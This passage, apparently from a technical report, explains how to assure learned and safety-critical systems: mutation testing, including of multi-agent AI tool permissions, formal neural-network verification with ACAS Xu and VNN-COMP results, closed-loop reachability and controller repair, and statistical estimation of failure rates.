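A model by Voas, which Stefani and colleagues summarise, gives three conditions for detecting a fault: a test must reach the faulty part, the fault must change the system's internal state, and that change must show in the output. The test at 150 bar reaches the altered limit in both mutants, but the pressure is above both limits, so the fault does not change the monitor's internal state. At 105 bar, the mutant with the limit of 110 wrongly classes the pressure as acceptable, and the error shows in the output because the monitor does not trip.

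A disturbance can also fail to change the monitor's output. If the monitor may trip only while the plant is running, a test at 105 bar during a shutdown makes the mutant reach the wrong conclusion, but neither the mutant nor the original trips. Stefani and colleagues point out that a test that enters a cell of the ODD meets only the condition of reaching the fault.

*MuMuTestUp* (2026), a tool that updates tests automatically, distinguishes mutants that no test reached from those that tests reached but did not detect. When tests reach a mutant but don't detect it, the tool strengthens the checks on the output. That would not help with tests at 50 and 150 bar, because the mutant's outputs match the original's at those pressures and only a new input can expose the fault.

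### Mutants that behave like the original

If the pressure gauge reports only whole numbers, a mutant that trips at 101 or more behaves the same as the correct monitor. No test can detect it, so it does not belong in the denominator of the score. No general procedure can recognise every such equivalent mutant, so engineers have to judge the doubtful ones. An auditor should check those judgements, because a team could reach 100% by declaring every surviving mutant equivalent.

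*STMutants* (2026), a collection of mutants for programs that control industrial machinery, includes a separate step to screen for equivalent mutants, since a mutant can compile correctly and still behave the same as the original program. It also notes that a count of detected mutants ignores severity. The monitor that trips at exactly 100 bar is a nuisance at worst, while the one that waits until 110 bar could damage the plant, but each counts as one mutant.

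### Oracles that check only for crashes

If the four pressure tests checked only that the monitor doesn't crash, both mutants would pass all four, and the score would fall from 100% to zero with the same inputs. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives an example from program repair, with eight subtly wrong versions of a corrected piece of code. A test that checked only that the original error no longer occurred caught at most one. A test that compared outputs with required values, on inputs chosen to distinguish the kinds of fault, caught all eight. The method gives no credit for catching a mutant that merely crashes, because almost any test would catch it.

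Counting every failure as a detection can also inflate the score. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of tests for computer-chip designs, at first counted mutants that did not compile. Its software also did not check that the unmodified design passed the official hidden tests, so if those test files had been missing, every mutant would have failed and the score would have been 100%. In the corrected results, simulation detected 1,105 of 1,149 mutants (96.2%), and 46 of the 60 test sets reached the required 95%, down from 49. Auditors can guard against this error by first confirming that the original system passes the tests.

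### Switching off a protection

An obvious mutant of a safety monitor is a copy with one protection missing. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do with outside tools. Its developers switched off five protections one at a time and reran 43 tests. Each change made between 2 and 15 tests fail. This is good evidence that the tests exercise those five protections, but little evidence that they would catch subtler faults, such as a protection that works only some of the time.

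Developers may also choose mutants that their tests are likely to catch. To avoid this, *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) froze a set of twelve checks before asking an outsider, who knew their titles but not their contents, to specify ten mutants. The checks detected five. Because the outsider was trying to defeat the checks, the 50% detection rate is not an estimate of how many ordinary faults they would detect. It is still more informative than a perfect score on mutants the developers had already used to repair their tests.

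Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in ten systems in which several AI agents share work. In a customer-service system, for example, the agent that answers common questions may not change seat bookings. A mutant lifts this ban, and most customers' requests still get the right answer. The study used 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs, with three runs per test and a majority vote to reduce the effect of chance. It applied three oracles to each set of tests:

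| Tests | Change in tools used, hand-overs or blocked calls | Change in outcome or order of steps | Forbidden call succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within two hand-overs of the start | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary tasks, up to two tests per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Every agent, permission, ban and hand-over | 100% | 100% | 100% |

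The last row is 100% by construction, because the full set of tests also determined which mutants counted as detectable. The other rows approximate common testing practice and are not suites that developers had written. Even so, the reason for the low scores in the last column probably applies widely. Ordinary tasks rarely give an agent a reason to make a forbidden call, so a tester has to ask the agent to make one.

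Removed bans were the hardest faults to detect, and the three smaller test sets scored only 19% to 28% on them with the outcome oracle. These mutants allowed no forbidden calls, though, because the software still blocked any tool that had not been explicitly permitted. The 55.9% is therefore the better measure of how well the best of the smaller sets detected dangerous permissions. *AgentAssay* reports separate scores for mutations of prompts, tools, models and context, which would similarly keep a good result in one area from hiding a poor one in another.

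### Mutants of learned systems

In the single neuron that implemented the shutdown rule, changing the weight on C from 1 to 0 creates a mutant that survives the tests TTF and FTF. Adding TFT detects it. Engineers can plant faults in several other parts of a learned system:

| What they change | Examples | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | add noise, shuffle weights, block a neuron | no |
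| Training data | wrong labels, missing or repeated examples | yes |
| Training settings | too few rounds, lower learning rate, different measure of error | yes |
| Rewards | reward only at the end of a run, less weight on later rewards | yes |
| Sensor inputs | noisy or false readings | only if the fault affects training |

An auditor can't change a closed component's weights or training, but can still alter the readings it receives, any adjustable thresholds and the connections around it.

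In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced eight ways to change training data or programs and eight ways to change a trained network directly. They scored a test set by the share of classes in which it exposed errors, averaged over the mutants. If the tests expose errors in three of ten classes for one mutant and five of ten for another, the score is (3 + 5) ÷ (2 × 10), or 40%. Counting detected mutants would have given almost every test set a high score, because a large set of images usually contains at least one that a mutant gets wrong. They also discarded mutants with error rates above 20%, which would have been too easy to detect.

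Balanced test sets scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class. A score that counts classes would be higher for balanced sets anyway, so this is weak evidence that the method can identify good tests. Ma and colleagues did not intend their mutants to imitate human mistakes, and later researchers tried to make mutants more realistic.

### Separating a fault from chance

Training the same network twice can produce different answers because the initial weights and other parts of the process are random. A mutant may therefore differ from the original by chance. To account for this, *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) trained each version 20 times. It counted a mutant as detected if the difference in accuracy, or a similar measure, was statistically significant at the 5% level and at least half a standard deviation.

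They derived 35 kinds of mutation from three studies of real faults and implemented 24. They excluded faults that cause crashes, since mutants based on them would be easy to detect. They scored the test data by comparing it with the training data, to which a network is usually most sensitive. For example, a mutation might remove up to 99% of the training examples. If the training data reveal the mutant once at least 5% are removed, but the test data reveal it only from 25%, the score is (99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5), or 79%.

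The experiments took 13,400 retrainings for five systems. For four of the systems, Humbatova and colleagues also made a weaker test set, mostly by removing the more informative inputs, and compared its score with that of the full set. DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, changes networks after training.

| System | DeepCrime, weak tests | DeepCrime, full tests | DeepMutation++, weak tests | DeepMutation++, full tests |
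|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.9% | 100% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Speaker recognition | 46.8% | 85.0% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Steering a car | 0% | 77.0% | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Direction of gaze | 62.2% | 92.5% | 27.7% | 33.4% |

DeepCrime separated the weak tests from the full ones much more clearly than DeepMutation++ did. Part of the difference may come from their formulas, because DeepMutation++ averages over individual inputs while DeepCrime evaluates the test set as a whole.

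Comparing average accuracy can make a larger test set worse at detecting mutants. Suppose a mutant is ten percentage points less accurate than the original on 100 images. Adding 900 images on which both do equally well reduces the difference to one point, and the larger test set may no longer detect the mutant. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) redefines detection to prevent this.

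### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that comparing average rewards could miss many mutants, because chance has a large effect on controllers that learn from rewards. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) instead compared how often the original controller and the mutant failed. They examined 2,787 online posts and code records, derived 15 kinds of mutation from real faults and implemented eight.

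They trained ten originals and ten copies of each mutant, with each original-mutant pair learning from the same sequence of situations. For each pair, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely a difference in failures is to arise by chance. If the original fails two of 50 tests and the mutant fails ten, the probability is about 3%, so the difference is significant. If the mutant fails six, the probability is about 27%, and the tests do not detect the mutant even though it failed three times as often as the original.

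Thomas and colleagues treated a mutant as probably equivalent if even the training situations revealed no difference between it and the original. This rule is practical, but it could exclude a mutant that is dangerous only in conditions missing from the training. They then compared weak tests, made up of situations the original handled comfortably, with strong tests designed to cause failures. They used two training algorithms, so each task has two scores.

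| Task | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 66%, 45% | 71%, 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8%, 31% | 73%, 77% |
| Parking a car | 20%, 3% | 95%, 53% |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 0%, 5% | 17%, 10% |

The researchers measured how well the mutants separated the two kinds of test by dividing the difference between the tests' scores by the strong tests' score. The humanoid reached 100% on this measure with one algorithm, although the strong tests detected only 17% of its mutants. A tool can therefore rank tests well even when the best available tests are inadequate.

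For each mutant, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate network to predict its failures and used that network to choose 100 strong tests, whereas the weak set had 50 tests. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would lack the advantage of such a network, because they would have no faulty copy to train it on.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests sensitive enough to detect small planted faults will also detect real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite strong evidence for this in ordinary software, including a study at Google, whereas activation coverage has shown little correlation with faults. To check the assumption for neural networks, they collected 86 real faults, such as unsuitable training settings and bad data, together with corrected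 versions. They planted faults in the corrected versions, trained every version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed each fault. They then calculated

coupling = (sum of the smaller of the two detection rates for each input) ÷ (sum of the mutant's detection rates)

similarity = (sum of the smaller rates) ÷ (sum of the larger rates).

Suppose three images expose a mutant in 100%, 40% and 0% of training runs, and a real fault in 80%, 40% and 80%. The smaller rates for each image add up to 1.2. Coupling is this sum divided by the sum of the mutant's rates, 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. Similarity divides by the sum of the larger rates instead, so it is only 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, because the third image exposes the real fault but never the mutant.

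Mutants made before training had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, and the highest similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues resolved ties in favour of these mutants, but their advantage was also clear in statistical tests that did not depend on this choice. Even so, median coupling was only about 0.6 for the best kinds of mutation before training and 0.5 for the best after it, and median similarity was at most about 0.25 for any kind. Unrelated faults are also likely to overlap somewhat, because almost any damage to a network can change its answer on an image it only just gets right.

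These results support using mutants to find weak tests, but a score of 90% does not mean that the tests would detect 90% of real faults. Many of the real faults combined several mistakes, whereas each mutant had one. Ahmed and colleagues also found cases where an insensitive oracle distorted the comparison. When a network had nearly memorised its data, accuracy hardly changed, so DeepCrime discarded many potentially useful mutants.

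Making realistic mutants by retraining took days for some of the systems, and Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which changing trained networks was about 150 times faster. *MuFF* (2025) weakens selected connections in a trained network and checks that the resulting mutants are stable. It produces mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime and reports that they separate weak tests from strong ones better, although Ahmed and colleagues describe its sensitivity as slightly lower than DeepCrime's. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) speeds up the running of such mutants by reusing stored calculations.

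A team with a limited budget could use quick weight changes to find gaps in its tests, then retrain a few mutants based on its past mistakes. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates new test inputs to detect surviving mutants. The team should keep some mutants out of that process to check whether the new tests also detect faults they were not designed to find.

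## Proving properties over whole regions of input

Even tests that detect every planted fault check only the inputs they contain, and a network may behave differently between two tested points. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a region. For a learned pressure monitor, the region might be every pressure from 105 to 150 bar at any temperature from 20 to 80 degrees, and the property might be that the monitor trips.

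### A proof small enough to follow by hand

The network below has two neurons. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative sum with zero.

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that y is at least −0.6. The verifier calculates the range of each sum, then the range of each neuron's output, then the lowest y that those ranges allow.

| Range of x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | First neuron | x₁ − x₂ | Second neuron | Lower bound on y |
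|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

The first bound, −1, is below −0.6, so it does not prove the property. It is not a counterexample either, since y could equal −1 only if x₁ were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 limits this inconsistency. Both halves then have a lower bound of −0.5, which proves the property for the whole region.

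The true minimum of y is 0. Splitting x₁ into n equal parts gives a lower bound of −1/n, so ten parts prove that y is at least −0.1, but no number of parts proves that it is at least 0.

### Three methods and three answers

The interval calculation is the simplest form of bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network from layer to layer. Better versions use straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

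y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

This proves the property without any splitting, because the formula keeps track of the fact that both neurons receive the same x₁.

Constraint solving splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is on or off. The first neuron's sum is never negative, so only the second neuron needs two cases. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂, and if it is on, y = 2x₂. Neither expression can be negative, which proves the exact minimum of 0. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method is fast for every network.

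The third method, splitting, divides a region when the bounds are too loose, either at an input value, as in the table, or at the point where a neuron switches on. Most leading verifiers calculate bounds, split where necessary and repeat. They can give three answers:

- **Proved:** every input in the region satisfies the property.
- **Counterexample:** the verifier has found an input that breaks it. For the property "y is at most 1.5", the input (1, 1) is a counterexample, because y is 2.
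- **Unknown:** the verifier ran out of time or memory, or its bounds were too loose.

An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but usually has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof. Some tools give guarantees weaker than a proof. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes guarantees backed by a mathematical proof from statistical ones, which allow for a stated margin of error.

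### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its tables of advisories take up more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers compressed them into 45 neural networks that total about 3 megabytes (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). Each network has 300 neurons and covers one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

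The standard test case has ten properties. For example, the network must order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the first attempts, each check took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an exact analysis still ran out of time on three networks for one property, while an approximate analysis verified only some of the cases.

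Verifiers now answer these questions in seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed about two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample.

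The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds, but never split a region, answered 46%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Not solved | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
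| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 s |
| Classify small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 min |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | about 20 min |

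The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool resolved every question about the largest network, but only 62% of those about two small transformers, whose operations are harder to bound than ReLU. Those transformers had only two or three layers, far fewer than a language model has. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region, and some of the questions about the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks.

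### How far to trust a verifier

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one. Some of these answers claimed that a counterexample existed but did not supply one that worked, which an auditor would notice. A false proof is harder to detect. The competition accepted a proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no other tool refuted was not penalised.

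A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's answers may be right, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a mistake. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

A tool can also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox does this when its sampling and optimisation indicate that no output breaks the property, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. It gave this answer for 115 of the ACAS Xu questions and was not penalised. An auditor should therefore ask which method produced each result, and repeat the important ones with an independent verifier. Verifiers have become easier to write. An AI coding tool wrote most of Vibecheck over two months, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers,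 none of which the organisers counted as incorrect.

### Following every possible run

A proof that ACAS Xu orders a turn does not establish that the turn avoids a collision. A search for violating trajectories can find a collision but can't rule one out. Closed-loop reachability can, by following all possible states forward together:

1. Enclose every possible starting state in one or more boxes, each with a range for every variable.
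2. Bound the actions that the network could choose anywhere in each box.
3. Calculate where those actions could take the system by the next step, including the states it would pass through on the way, and enclose the results in new boxes.
4. Repeat from the new boxes.

If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps checked. If all the boxes at one step also lie inside the boxes from the previous step, the system is safe for any length of time.

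The boxes usually include some states that the system can't reach, and the next step treats these as reachable. Suppose the possible positions form a square and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. After one step, an upright box around the tilted square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that whole box, so the new box is twice as wide as the original square. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the calculated box is 16 times as wide and may touch an obstacle the system can't reach. The error also grows when the controller might choose different actions in different parts of a box, because the verifier has to account for all of them. Splitting the boxes reduces both problems but can produce millions of boxes.

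Clavière and colleagues applied forward reachability to ACAS Xu with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, and obtained only a partial proof of safety. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards to see whether a normal encounter could lead to any of them. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so they only had to run the networks at grid points. This works for a network of any size and does not require its weights. An auditor could use it on a closed component with few inputs if the supplier builds the same rounding into the product.

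Within a minute, Bak and Tran found collisions in the rounded system that also happened in the original one. In one case, the aircraft was already leaving the path of a faster intruder behind it when the network turned it back. They also ran 150 million random simulations of aircraft at the same altitude, and about 11 per million ended in a near collision. In all of these, the aircraft with ACAS Xu was flying at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward method found a collision at 882 feet per second.

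The rounded system was not safe over its full range of speeds, but Bak and Tran proved it safe in two narrower settings. With the system's own aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the proof took about a minute. With the system's own aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Both proofs assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight, and they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could happen between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

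### Repairing a controller when the proof fails

When a proof fails, developers could retrain the controller, but retraining on failures can make it worse elsewhere, as Kang and colleagues found with their walking robot. In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues published *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), which describes a way to change only the parts of a controller that prevent the proof. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

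1. It follows the boxes forward until one of them could lead to an unsafe state.
2. It looks for a different action in that box that would keep the system safe.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change, because a car may already be going too fast to stop.
4. A solver combines all the necessary changes into one controller that stays close to the original.
5. It repeats the proof with the new controller.

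ReachECO requires a sound model of how the system moves and a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells, always taking the same action within a cell. Given these, any controller it returns is provably safe in the model. If it can't find a repair, it reports "unknown". Kresse and colleagues used a kind of learned controller that can be written exactly as a logic circuit. Its finite list of cells and actions gives an auditor some of what is missing from an ordinary network, although the list may be far too long to read.

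| Task | Before repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five controllers | unsafe | proved safe for unlimited time; 8% to 13% of cells changed on average |
| Docking a spacecraft, least safe of three controllers | 75.9% of sampled runs safe | proved safe until docked; 3,309 cells changed, less than 0.001% |
| Steering a car past two obstacles | 1,000 of 1,000 sampled runs safe | proved safe; 39 cells changed in 42 seconds |

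The cruise-control repairs took an average of 2 seconds when the researchers specified in advance which states made a collision unavoidable, and 19 seconds when they did not. For comparison, they retrained conventional networks for the same task with a method that aims for safety but does not prove it, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every sampled run.

In the steering example, simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells, so the repairs may have fixed rare failures or merely removed false alarms caused by boxes that were too large. The number of changed cells is therefore not a count of faults, and the result does not show that the original controller was dangerous. Kresse and colleagues tested systems with few variables, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

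### Mapping the proved part of an ODD

A verifier rarely proves a property over a whole ODD, but engineers can run it on each cell separately and record the results on a map. A test in one of the VerticalCAS cells covers a single point, whereas a proof covers the whole cell. For a controller in a closed loop, each cell should represent a range of starting conditions, and the property should apply to the whole run. Each cell gets one of four labels:

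- **Proved:** the verifier proved the property for every point in the cell.
- **Failed:** a test broke the property, or a counterexample did so when the engineers ran it on the actual controller.
- **Tested only:** the verifier's answer was "unknown", but the tests in the cell passed.
- **Unknown:** there is neither a proof nor a test.

The following invented map is for a cruise control approaching a slower car.

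| Closing speed | Gap 10–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–70 m | 70–90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m/s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 5–10 m/s | tested only | proved | proved | proved |
| 10–15 m/s | failed | tested only | proved | proved |
| 15–20 m/s | failed | unknown | tested only | proved |

The verifier has proved ten of the 16 cells, or 62.5%. Engineers can raise this share by splitting the cells labelled "tested only" or "unknown". Suppose they take the cell that covers speeds of 10–15 m/s and gaps of 30–50 metres, split it at 40 metres, and the verifier proves the half with the larger gaps. The proved area is then 10.5 of the original 16 cells, or 65.6%.

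They should calculate the share by size:

proved share = (total size of the proved cells) ÷ (size of the whole ODD).

If they counted cells instead, they could split each of the ten proved cells into four and report 40 of 46 cells proved, or 87%, without proving anything new. They could also weight each cell by how often real driving falls inside it, which would matter if most journeys involved low closing speeds.

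A cell can fail because no controller could satisfy the property there. A car that is closing on the car ahead at 15 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to match its speed, so no controller could prevent a collision from 10 metres away. Engineers should mark such states separately and check that the rest of the system keeps the car out of them. They should also record the property, the verifier and the assumptions behind each proof, and repeat the proofs whenever the network changes.

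### What a proof leaves open

The property may be too weak. For example, a network could satisfy the ACAS Xu property about turning and still turn the wrong way. A proof can also be vacuous, just as a test can, if the rule's condition is never true in the region.

The model of the surroundings may also be wrong. In the cruise-control study by Kresse and colleagues, the car ahead kept a constant speed, so the proof does not cover sudden braking. Engineers can make the model less exact, for example by allowing the car ahead to brake at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. The proof then covers more situations, but the boxes grow faster and the proof is more likely to fail.

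Rounding can invalidate an otherwise correct proof. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, and two computers may round differently. A verifier could therefore prove that a network's output y is at least −0.6, and the network could still output −0.6000001. The organisers of VNN-COMP accept outputs that miss a limit by up to 0.0001 when they check counterexamples, but acknowledge that they can't settle every borderline case. Engineers can avoid most of these cases by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

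Regions are hard to define for images. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a pedestrian, so verifiers usually take one photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. One network in VNN-COMP classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the proven share was 35.5% for a network of the same design trained to resist them, but that network classified only 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Both proven shares are percentages of a set of test photographs, not of an ODD. Regions based on physical changes can also be tiny. In another benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

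Text inputs raise a similar problem. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP receive each sentence as 30 numbers, and the region is a box around several versions of the same sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples may be points in the box that don't correspond to any real sentence, and another wording of the same request could fall outside the box.

Engineers can also connect the network to a generative model that creates images from a few numbers. One benchmark for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway generated images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. Verifiers answered 59 of the benchmark's 60 questions with a proof and the other with a counterexample. These proofs apply only to images that the generative model can produce, so engineers still need to test the network on real photographs, including some from a dirty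 or damaged camera.

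## Estimating what the tests have not yet seen

No matter how many photographs engineers collect, the network will meet new ones in use. If the engineers choose their tests at random, statistics can help them estimate both the chance that the system will fail in use and the chance that the next run will show a kind of behaviour that no test has shown. These two chances can be very different. For example, a monitor that misses 2% of pedestrians in rain keeps failing in a way its testers already know, while a warehouse robot may take a new route and arrive safely.

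### The limit after tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p, engineers look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n. Solving the formula for n gives the number of tests needed.

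| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The 95% means that a system that fails more often than the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. If the plan allows for one failure from the start, a team needs about 47,400 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The team can't switch to that plan after seeing a failure, and if it repairs the fault, it has a new system and must restart the count.

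The formula counts only the failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle detects half of all failures, the limit on the true failure rate doubles. The limit on a safety monitor's miss rate depends only on the tests in which the monitor should raise an alarm.

### Weighting the tests by use

A failure rate measured in testing applies only to the mix of conditions tested. The operational profile gives the probability of each condition in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which takes the idea from a 1993 work by Musa, argues that any reliability assessment of a learned classifier should model this profile explicitly.

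If engineers have divided the ODD into cells, they can multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results. In this invented example, they ran 1,000 tests in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share of use, mild region | Share of use, snowy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Rain | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| Snow | 100 | 1% | 10% |
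| Weighted failure rate | | 0.28% | 1.18% |

The unweighted rate is 111 in 3,000, or 3.7%, which is wrong for both regions. The same controller would fail about four times as often in the snowy region as in the mild one.

The profile matters even when no test fails. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, only if the tests follow the profile. If the engineers ran 1,000 in each condition, the limit for the mild region is about 0.27%, because all the remaining failures could be in dry weather, which makes up 90% of use but had only 1,000 tests. But if the tests follow the profile, only 30 of the 3,000 would be in snow, and 30 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5% there. An auditor should therefore ask for a limit for each dangerous condition as well as the overall one.

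The profile can also guide the search for faults. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that tests for adversarial inputs usually ignore the profile and may waste effort on unrealistic or very rare inputs. They propose looking for adversarial inputs that the system is relatively likely to encounter.

### Making rare events common

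When failures are very rare, engineers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = (probability of its conditions in real use) ÷ (probability in the tests)

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) ÷ (number of runs).

Suppose a large sensor error occurs in one journey in 10,000, but engineers include such an error in half of their 1,000 simulated journeys. Each of those 500 runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of them fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random testing would take about 100,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

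The estimate can seem more reliable than it is, because a single failure among the 500 ordinary journeys, which each have a weight of about 2, would have raised it 200-fold. By the zero-failure formula, 500 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6% in ordinary conditions. The engineers need other evidence about those conditions, such as many more ordinary runs or a proof covering those cells.

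*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods of this kind to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Both methods found failures, but plain random testing found none. To estimate a failure rate from such failures, engineers must also know how often that noise occurs on real roads.

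Recent methods adjust their sampling as results show where failures occur. In numerical examples, the method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) accurately estimated failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. This would be more useful to an auditor than a guarantee that holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

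### The chance of seeing something new

The second unknown resembles a problem in biology. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts that in the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years catching butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species another expedition might find. Alan Turing and I.J. Good worked on a related question while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Their answer depends on the number of species seen exactly once.

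In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, with test runs as the catches and kinds of program behaviour as the species. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next run shows a new class ≈ (classes seen exactly once) ÷ (number of runs).

If 12 behaviour classes appear exactly once in 10,000 runs, the chance is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

This works because a run chosen at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next run. It would be new compared with the other 9,999 only if its class appeared once, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 runs. Strictly, the estimate therefore applies after 9,999 runs, but the difference is negligible here.

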